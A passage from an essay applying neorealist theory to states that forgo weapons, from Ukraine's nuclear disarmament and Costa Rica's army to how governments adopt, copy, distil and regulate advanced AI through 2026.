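The popular lesson still has some force. Even a few working nuclear bombs would have made Western governments more cautious toward Libya. Gaddafi gave up the chance of getting them, and the better relations he got in return lasted about seven years. But a bomb would have been much less use against the uprising, because he could hardly have threatened to drop one on Benghazi. Without the air campaign, he might have crushed the rebels or faced years of civil war, as Bashar al-Assad did in Syria.

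Libya also shows that a ruler and a state can suffer different punishments. Gaddafi was killed, and his country has had rival governments for much of the time since. But Libya kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations, so it would be listed as a survivor in most counts of state death.

### What Ukraine controlled, and what it received

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had more nuclear weapons on its soil than any country except Russia and the United States. Soviet crews had stationed 176 intercontinental missiles there. Of these, 130 carried six warheads each and 46 carried ten:

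130 × 6 + 46 × 10 = 1,240 warheads

There were also several hundred cruise missiles for bombers and a few thousand smaller battlefield weapons. The battlefield weapons had all gone to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine had these weapons but could not launch them, because commanders in Moscow held the codes. The Ukrainian government took administrative control of the troops who guarded the missiles and said it could block a launch. The intercontinental missiles were also much better suited to distant American targets than to nearby Russian ones.

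Ukraine might have overcome some of these problems. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built many Soviet missiles, and a firm in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems. The cruise missiles would probably have been the easiest to adapt. But Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads and no way to enrich uranium. Within a decade or so, it would have had to build a nuclear weapons industry to replace its ageing warheads.

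Ukraine would have had to do this during an economic collapse in which prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993. The United States made clear that aid and normal relations depended on disarmament, and Russia might have tried to seize the weapons before Ukraine learned to use them. Mearsheimer nevertheless argued in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that Ukraine should keep them, because it had no other reliable way to deter Russia. The political scientist Steven Miller answered in the same issue that a Ukrainian deterrent would be weak for years and would make a crisis with Russia more likely.

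Ukraine could therefore have kept a deterrent, but doing so would have been costly, and most dangerous at the beginning. Its leaders bargained instead. In a January 1994 agreement, Russia promised fuel for Ukraine's power stations and the United States promised help with dismantling the missiles. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

In December 1994 Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum. The other three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to threaten it, attack it or put economic pressure on it. They also promised to ask the United Nations Security Council, where Russia had a veto, to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. All four agreed to consult each other if questions arose about these commitments. No country promised to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on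 the word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for commitments like those to NATO members.

Russia broke the memorandum when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded in 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money, which the memorandum did not require, but they did not send troops.

Russia probably would not have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine on the scale of 2022, since no country has ever tried to conquer one that had nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons have not always deterred smaller attacks. Argentina landed on the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had the bomb, and Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. A nuclear Ukraine might still have lost Crimea in a quick operation by soldiers without insignia.

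Disarmament alone doesn't explain the invasion either. Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil and signed similar memorandums in Budapest, but Russia has invaded neither. Both remained its allies, while Ukraine tried to move closer to the West. A realist could answer that Kazakhstan and Belarus were punished too, by having to stay close to Moscow. Belarus has hosted Russian nuclear weapons since 2023.

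### North Korea and Iran

North Korea, by contrast, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, and by most estimates it now has several dozen. Nobody has invaded it, and the Kim family still rules. Sanctions have helped keep it one of the poorest countries in Asia.

Nobody invaded North Korea between 1953 and 2006 either. It had thousands of guns within range of Seoul and, from 1961, an alliance treaty with China. In 1994 the US government seriously considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but decided against it, partly because it feared a war that might destroy Seoul. North Korea therefore already had a deterrent while it worked on its bomb, which Libya never did.

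Iran spent years close to a bomb without building one. In 2015 it agreed with six world powers to limit uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* records that President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and that Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, a short technical step from the weapons-grade level of 90%. In 2022 an adviser to the supreme leader said Iran could make a bomb but had not decided to.

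Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants they hit. They attacked again on 28 February 2026, beginning a longer war in which their airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Iranian Leaders Killed in Israeli-US War* (2026) recounts. Trump had said the war would allow Iranians to overthrow their government. According to Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026), months of fighting had not removed the clerical leadership.

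The June memorandum that declared the war over called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). It left the future of the nuclear programme to later talks, and by mid-July renewed fighting was already weakening the memorandum, according to Reuters' *Explainer-Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026).

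Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Sharifi writes in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that Khamenei's death weakened the taboo, and that by October 2026 prominent figures were publicly demanding a bomb. In November, members of parliament were debating whether to change nuclear doctrine and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Iran was quietly negotiating with the United States at the same time, Salem (2026) reports in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*.

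Outsiders cannot tell how much of Iran's nuclear programme is left. Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

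Iranians who want a bomb say their country suffered because it did not have one. Israel and the United States said they attacked because Iran was getting too close to having one. Both claims can be right if a state is in most danger while it approaches a weapon. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 before either country could make a bomb.

An invented example shows what this means for a government's choice. Let a be the yearly chance of a serious attack during m years of building a weapon, and b the yearly chance during n years of having it. The chance of at least one attack is then:

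1 − (1 − a)^m × (1 − b)^n

Suppose a state faces a 10% risk of attack each year for the five years it spends building a bomb, then 0.5% a year for the next twenty-five. Its chance of being attacked over the thirty years is about 48%. If a state that never tries to build one faces a 1% risk each year, its chance is about 26%, so restraint is safer. But if the yearly risk without a bomb is 3%, the chance rises to about 60%, and trying to build one is safer. North Korea's artillery lowered its risk while it was building. Iran relied on missiles and allied militias abroad, which did not prevent the attacks on it.

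Iran is therefore weak evidence about forgoing. It never gave up the option of a bomb or convinced its enemies that it had.

### Waltz's forecast about Japan

In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz expected Japan to become a great power again and to acquire nuclear weapons. He thought a country with such a large economy would find it hard to go without them while its neighbours had them, and called the choice not to become a great power a "structural anomaly".

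Japan has been able to build a bomb for decades. It has an advanced nuclear industry and keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about a thousand weapons by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure of eight kilograms each. Its reasons to want a bomb have also grown, as North Korea has fired missiles over Japan and China has enlarged its arsenal to more than 600 warheads. Japan still has no nuclear weapons thirty-three years after the forecast.

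Japan's nuclear policy rests on three principles, which Prime Minister Satō Eisaku announced in 1967 and the lower house of parliament adopted in 1971. Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let them into the country. Governments have applied the third principle less strictly than the others. Satō secretly agreed in 1969 that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency, and an official panel concluded in 2010 that earlier governments had tacitly let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports.

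The current argument is about this third principle. Before she took office, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae wanted to revise it. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that in October 2026 she told parliament that the government still upheld the principles, but that there was "still room for discussion" about how the country's security documents describe them. Her junior coalition partner wants a review to make American nuclear protection more effective. One reason, according to Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), is a new American sea-launched nuclear missile, which the US Navy expects to deploy after 2032 on submarines that could visit the base at Yokosuka.

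Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that by November the government was considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies. This drew protests. On 4 December China's state broadcaster cited Japanese reports that an expert panel would probably favour keeping the principles, while noting that some want to discuss the third. The government aims to finish the revision by 18 December.

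The weapons under discussion are American, so even the boldest of these proposals would bind Japan more closely to the United States without giving it a bomb of its own. Waltz wrote in 2000 that nuclear weapons change how some states provide for their own security "and possibly for others'", and the last part describes Japan fairly well. His theory can allow for an ally's protection, but his forecast has not come true so far. A defender can still plausibly say that Japan will build a bomb once it stops trusting the United States.

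Japan also gives up less by not building a nuclear weapon than a state that would need twenty years to build one, because Japan could do it within perhaps a year or two. The ability to build a weapon does not always substitute for having one, as Iran's experience shows. But Japan accepts inspections, is allied with the strongest nuclear power, and has not threatened to destroy anyone.

### The United States gives up biological weapons

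On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks. The army had worked on the programme for more than 25 years and had developed weapons using anthrax and other diseases. By 1973 it had destroyed these weapons, but research on vaccines and other defences continued.

Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. His advisers considered them unreliable because they depended on the weather and might take days to work. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks on its cities. Biological weapons could be far more useful to countries that could not afford a nuclear programme, so an American programme that showed how to make them might do the United States more harm than good.

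The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Its scientists worked on plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat, and President Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

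This is the clearest case in which a great power gave up a weapon while its main rival built more of it. The United States was not attacked and kept its rank among the great powers. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and its enormous biological weapons program did not prevent this. Nuclear weapons explain most of this result, because a Soviet leader considering a plague attack on American cities would have had to expect nuclear retaliation.

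Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans had a hidden programme like their own. A state that gives up a weapon and keeps its word may therefore still fail to slow its rival down if the rival cannot check that the weapon is gone.

The outcome was also partly luck. American intelligence agencies badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. If war had broken out, American doctors might have faced diseases they had not prepared for. The government could give up the weapon and still monitor other countries' programmes and maintain its defences.

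### Costa Rica abolishes its army

José Figueres took power in Costa Rica in 1948 after winning a short civil war, and abolished the army on 1 December. The 1949 constitution made this permanent. The army was small, and Figueres had good reason to fear that its officers would overthrow him, which was a more obvious danger than an attack by a foreign army.

Within two weeks, supporters of the defeated side crossed the border from Nicaragua with the backing of its dictator, Anastasio Somoza. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States under the Rio Treaty, a mutual defence agreement that had come into force that month, and the organisation arranged a settlement. In January 1955 another force invaded from Nicaragua. The organisation sent observers, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. The invaders soon withdrew.

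In 2010 Nicaragua moved soldiers into a disputed wetland at the mouth of the San Juan River. Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice, which decided in 2015 that the land was Costa Rican. Costa Rica has also avoided the coups and civil wars its neighbours suffered, and it could spend on schools and clinics what they spent on soldiers.

Costa Rica gave up more than any other state described here, and the results have been good. But it has a police force that can fight small groups, it borders only Nicaragua and Panama, and the United States would not have let a rival power take a country so near the Panama Canal. Very small states without armies have mostly survived in similar circumstances. Costa Rica's case adds evidence from actual invasions, in which it received outside help.

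### How these cases became famous

People who write about restraint tend to choose examples whose outcomes support their view. Supporters of disarmament cite Costa Rica and South Africa, where it went well, and opponents cite Libya and Ukraine, where it went badly. Perrin's book became popular partly because its story appealed to readers who hoped the world could give up nuclear weapons.

Whether a state looks like a success also depends on the date chosen. In 2010, Libya and Ukraine could have been listed as successes, since Libya had escaped sanctions and Ukraine had been at peace for nearly two decades. Japan would have looked like a complete success in 1850 and a failure in 1860.

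About thirty governments have seriously explored building nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. Many of the others get little attention because nothing dramatic followed. Switzerland studied the bomb for decades and disbanded its last committee on the subject in 1988. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival programmes, set up an agency in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities, so neither had to stop alone. Taiwan gave up its programme under American pressure in 1988. China still threatens to take the island by force, and the outcome is not yet known.

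A fair test would start with every state that could have had a given weapon at a certain date, regardless of what happened to those states later. It would compare those that went without the weapon with those that got it and were in similar danger. A handful of famous cases cannot support that comparison, but they can show how states managed without a weapon. Four conditions account for most of the good results. Several states met more than one of these conditions, so the table does not show which would have been enough alone.

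| Condition | Where it helped | How it failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Tokugawa Japan, for about two centuries | Steamships brought a stronger power to Japan's coast in 1853 |
| A protector | Japan since 1945, Costa Rica, and Sweden informally before 2024 | Ukraine had promises from four-power talks in 1994 but no ally bound to fight for it |
| A substitute weapon | American nuclear weapons after 1969, and Sweden's large air force | Libya had no other way to deter Western air forces in 2011 |
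| Low military value | American biological weapons, and South Africa's bombs once Cuban troops were leaving Angola | A deterrent that looked too costly to Ukraine in 1994 would have been worth far more in 2022 |

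## How states have responded to rivals' AI so far

If neorealists are right, governments that face strong rivals should now be adopting advanced AI quickly, copying whatever works and citing their rivals' progress as the reason. Events in 2025 and 2026 allow a first check, as long as we separate three kinds of adoption: training frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day) at home, using AI in the military, and promoting its use across the economy. A country can do one without the others, since an army or a bank can run a model that a foreign company trained.

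### American and Chinese plans for frontier models

China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. The council noted that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to become more competitive, listed the areas where China lagged, and set a goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must recognise its gaps and rely on itself to close them.

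American officials cite China in the same way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. In July his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which begins with the claim that the United States is competing for global dominance in AI.

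Both governments therefore give the reason Waltz would expect. Chinese officials write about catching up with a leader, as his theory of imitation describes. American officials mostly write about staying ahead, and one way to do that is to stop others from copying. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and announced further restrictions in November 2026. The Treaty of Versailles had a similar purpose when it barred Germany from having tanks and a general staff.

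It is hard to say how much of the American AI effort comes from rivalry between states, because companies train nearly all frontier models and pay for most of the work. OpenAI and Google would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry.

### How Chinese developers learn from American models

In distillation, developers train one AI model on the output of a stronger one. They put many questions to the stronger model (the teacher), keep the useful answers, and train a smaller model (the student) to reproduce them. For an answer of n words, training reduces the student's average error:

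error = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student gives the teacher's first word, p₂ is the probability it gives the second word after seeing the first, and so on. If the student typically gives the teacher's next word a probability of 10%, the error is about 2.3. If training raises that probability to 50%, the error falls to about 0.7.

Gilli and Gilli argued that advanced weapons are hard to copy because engineers never write down much of what they know. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, partly gets around this problem. Those answers reflect some of the skill of the stronger model's developers, and anyone with access to the model can collect them. However, the student doesn't acquire all of the stronger model's abilities, and the student's developers still need chips.

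Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In an early project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it.

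In a joint advisory on distillation, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models. The agencies allege that the companies gained access through a grey market of resellers, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

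The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that. This suggests that the agencies were careless about dates, though it doesn't disprove the main accusation. Moonshot denied using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The available evidence shows that Chinese developers distil American models, but not how much of their progress comes from it.

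The motives for distillation are also mixed. Chinese government documents encourage it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models. Developers in other countries also distil models simply to save money. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too much could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A country that copies this way can follow the leader closely but will struggle to overtake it.

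### American companies and Chinese models

American companies have been adopting Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and adapt the models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

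The committees found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. This was an ordinary commercial choice rather than emulation in Waltz's sense, since no government made it and fear of China played no part. The committees object that the models come from a rival state's industry, and compare them with Huawei's network equipment. Congress's intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

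The committees' response does look like emulation. They believe Beijing spreads open models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and they quote the State Council's goal of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". In their first group of recommendations, they propose building an American alternative. If Congress does so, the United States will be copying a practice because it worked for its main rival.

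The committees' report comes from politicians who want action against China, and its account of Beijing's intentions fits that aim. But ordinary commercial reasons could explain much of the behaviour it describes. For example, a company that can't sell easily in the United States may give its models away to win users. The committees themselves mention that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

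### AI in military strategies

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a six-page AI strategy memorandum. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, called military AI a race and ordered seven projects, including one on swarms and one on AI agents for planning and battle management. Under the strategy, new commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that he would rather risk AI systems that don't reliably do what their users intend than lose time.

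Like Tirpitz, Hegseth gave competition as his reason. But he named no rival country, described no foreign system, and wrote that the United States already had a lead. He wanted his department to work like the American AI industry, with small teams competing on results. Sociologists who study imitation would call this an organisation copying a successful one nearby. So rivalry between states can speed up adoption without any state copying another.

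Chinese documents are closer to Waltz's pattern. China's government wrote in a 2019 white paper that the United States was pursuing absolute military superiority through new technology, and that China's army lagged far behind the leading ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (Reuters, 2026) draws on more than 80 relevant papers and patents found by reporters and an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. In a 2025 paper, researchers in a military intelligence unit described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it would fit on a drone.

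Papers and patents show that Chinese military researchers consider American models worth learning from, though an army may never use most of what its researchers try.

### Copying the Shahed drone

The clearest case of military copying involves the Shahed-136, a slow, propeller-driven Iranian drone that flies up to 2,000 kilometres and explodes on its target. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in the autumn of 2022 and later built them under licence. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026) gives an estimate that one Russian factory aimed to make 25,000 a year and was probably making about 18,500.

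The US military then copied the drone. An American official told The War Zone that US forces had obtained a Shahed and reverse-engineered it (*U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*, 2026). Iran had based the Shahed on an Israeli concept that itself had German roots. The US copy, LUCAS, began as a training target and costs about $35,000, while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs roughly $2 million. The Aviationist's *U.S. Establishes Task Force to Employ One-Way-Attack Drones in Middle East* (2025) reports that US Central Command set up a task force for the drones on 3 December 2025. Central Command first used them in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran, which replied with Shaheds of its own. One hit the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain.

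The strongest military in the world copied Iran's, a much weaker one, because Iran had found something cheap that worked. This is strong evidence that competition caused the copying, since states don't copy Iran's armed forces for prestige. It also contradicts Waltz's expectation that states would copy the most capable country.

Russia and Ukraine have copied each other faster. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, and Russia had one by November 2025. Russian troops began flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't stop, and Ukrainian units soon had them too. The United States first used a weapon similar to the Shahed drone more than three years after Russia's first Shahed attacks. Waltz predicted that states copy sooner when they are more heavily engaged in the competition. We can tell that Russia and Ukraine are heavily engaged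 because they are at war, without inferring it from how fast they copy.

Ukraine also developed a substitute, an interceptor drone that costs about $2,500. If only one interceptor in four hit its target, Ukraine would spend $10,000 on each Shahed it destroyed. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2024 that each Shahed cost Russia $80,000 to build, eight times as much.

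These drones are weaker evidence about advanced AI than their fame suggests. A standard Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. LUCAS drones can coordinate with each other, according to the official, but people still supervise them. Under Horowitz's theory, simple, cheap weapons should spread quickly, so the spread of these drones doesn't show how quickly armies could copy an AI system that requires thousands of specialists and a large data centre.

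### Europe postpones its rules

In August 2025 China's State Council set targets for the use of AI across the economy, with new kinds of AI devices and agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This kind of policy follows from Ding's argument that, for great powers, using a technology widely matters more than inventing it first.

The European Union took a more cautious course. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

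The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and gave practical reasons. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and several member governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. But the proposal was also part of a package that the Commission presented as a way to help European companies compete. The package followed a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology and partly blamed regulation.

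Officials did cite competition, but they meant productivity and market share, not military danger. They also faced American pressure. Vice President JD Vance told European leaders in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and American companies lobbied against the rules. Even without competition or outside pressure, the unfinished standards would have been a good reason for some delay. The EU kept the duties and changed their dates, although it would have had reason to repeal them if fear of falling behind had been its only motive.

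### What middle powers mean by sovereign AI

Governments that can't match American or Chinese spending often talk about "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres or data under their own country's control. Canada announced a sovereign computing strategy worth up to C$2 billion in December 2024. In January 2025 Britain's government adopted a plan for the country to develop its own AI rather than rely only on AI made elsewhere. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to compete in building a national model.

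These governments say they mainly fear dependence on foreign suppliers, even friendly ones. Waltz expected this as well, because he thought states in anarchy would try not to rely too much on others, even when trade made everyone richer.

South Korea and Singapore both want AI models that serve their own languages and companies, but they differ in how much foreign technology they accept. South Korea dropped a team led by the internet company Naver in January 2026, after it emerged that the team's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen.

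Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025 and made its weights and details of its training data public. It was much less capable than the leading models, and its makers emphasised openness more than matching the Americans. A neorealist would see little balancing in this, though a small country with friendly neighbours has little reason to balance.

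### AI strategies and safety institutes

Some copying has little to do with rivals. Canada published the first national AI strategy in March 2017, and about 70 governments had one by 2024. Mauritius, an island state without an army, published its strategy in 2018, though no plausible enemy could have forced it to. A government can also write a strategy without building anything. Meyer and colleagues' thought experiment, in which a newly discovered island society soon adopts the standard institutions of a modern state, could explain this kind of copying.

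AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, spread in much the same way. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around a summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had followed by the end of 2024. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of institutes. Australia was a founding member but did not announce its own institute until a year later.

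AI safety institutes don't make a country stronger than its rivals, and Australia joined the network of institutes before it had one of its own. Both facts are consistent with states copying each other to gain acceptance. The British institute does substantive work, however. It has a large technical staff and tests leading companies' models. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own, so the fashionable model had changed within two years.

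China introduced a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It is more a network of existing institutions than a new agency. It gives the foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to, which fits Spruyt's argument that governments find it easier to deal with organisations like their own.

### Which states accept limits on autonomous weapons

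States have discussed restraint in military AI most openly when it comes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The UN General Assembly has voted on resolutions about them every year since 2023. The resolutions are not binding and mostly call for further talks, but the votes make governments take a position.

The table takes the official total for the first vote from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and the 2025 result from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The countries listed for the first vote come from Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty.

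| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Some of the states against | Some of the states that abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia, India, Belarus | China, Israel, Iran, Türkiye |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea | China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Poland |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States, Israel | China, Iran, Poland, Türkiye |

Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the states that abstained in 2024 included Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All of them are close to Russia, and Ukraine was fighting it. This is what the neorealist argument predicts, and we can judge their exposure from geography, independently of how they voted. The fit is weaker in 2025, when only Poland of these states still abstained. The three Baltic states and Poland also decided in 2025 to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines,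 which they had joined when Russia seemed less dangerous.

The United States voted against the resolution in 2025, after neither opposing it nor abstaining in 2023 or 2024. It also changed its vote from yes to no on a broader resolution about military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its explanation that the resolution might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". In it, the United States objected to global regulation and did not mention a rival's weapons, though Klare connects the objection with Trump's talk of a race for dominance. Between the 2024 and 2025 votes, DeepSeek released R1 and a new American president took office, and it isn't clear from the explanation which mattered more.

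China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that a ban would cover few weapons anyone wants to build.

The main negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons take place in Geneva among the 128 members of a convention on conventional weapons, where a single country can block a decision. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the members promised only to work on a possible agreement for two more years. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

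*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons at once. None of them borders Russia or is a leading developer of such weapons, so they would give up little under a ban. A government can also vote for a ban every year and keep developing autonomous drones until its rivals agree to stop. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the most recent total, but it doesn't show how many of those states would forgo the weapons before their rivals did.

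States agree more about nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use them. Yet the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against a 2025 resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. Britain, France and the United States had already promised to keep such control, so they seem to have objected more to the resolution than to the principle.

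### No capable state has gone without

No government with the money and skill to get a frontier AI model built at home has announced that it will do without one. Japan and Germany are rich enough to try and don't lead the field, but neither has renounced the technology. Many other countries lack the chips, electricity and engineers. They are like states that can't get a weapon, so any later troubles they have would be weak evidence about what happens to states that choose to hold back.

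Governments have given up particular uses of AI. For example, since February 2025 the EU has banned AI systems that score people's social behaviour in certain harmful ways. But its AI Act exempts military systems, where pressure from rivals should be strongest.

The record so far can show which states adopt AI and what reasons they give, but not whether states that refuse it will suffer, because no state has refused. Even if a government had given up advanced AI when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it would have gone without for only four years, whereas Sweden has gone without nuclear weapons for more than half a century. Any loss of power from refusing could still be too small to notice.

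The reasons given publicly for AI policies also may not be the real ones. Hegseth cited an AI race when he ordered his department to set up a board that can waive rules, and companies that want lighter regulation have an incentive to mention China. Tirpitz similarly cited the British fleet to argue for battleships. Historians of the European armies could compare such public arguments with cabinet papers and officers' letters, but most of the equivalent papers on AI will stay closed for decades.

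## What the argument predicts for a state that forgoes advanced AI

Any claim about what would happen to a state that refused advanced AI is still a forecast. Waltz's theory cannot tell us whether such a state would fall behind its rivals, or how far. That depends on five further questions:

- How large a military or economic advantage does AI give the states that use it?
- How fast does the gap between them and an abstainer grow?
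- Can the abstainer change its mind and catch up?
- Can allies or nuclear weapons make up for what it lacks?
- Does it have a strong rival that would exploit its weakness?

The argument predicts the harshest outcome, conquest or near-total submission, only if AI gives a huge advantage, the gap grows too fast to close, nothing can substitute for AI and a rival is ready to act. If any one of these conditions fails, the predicted outcome is milder. A state that could catch up within two years would probably copy its rivals late, after a scare. A state with a dependable ally would lose influence more than safety. If AI helped armies only a little, even an exposed state might lose rank so slowly that its government hardly noticed.

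What the government gives up also matters. If it doesn't train frontier models but lets its army and companies use foreign ones, it would depend on foreign suppliers. If it forbids their use as well, it would miss any economic gains that other states get from AI.

### What a two-year lag amounts to

Suppose the leading state's relevant AI capability doubles every d years, and another state reaches each level L years later. The leader's advantage is then:

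gap = 2^(L/d)

A leader two years ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four years, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every six months. The consequences of holding back for two years could therefore be very different depending on how fast the technology is advancing.

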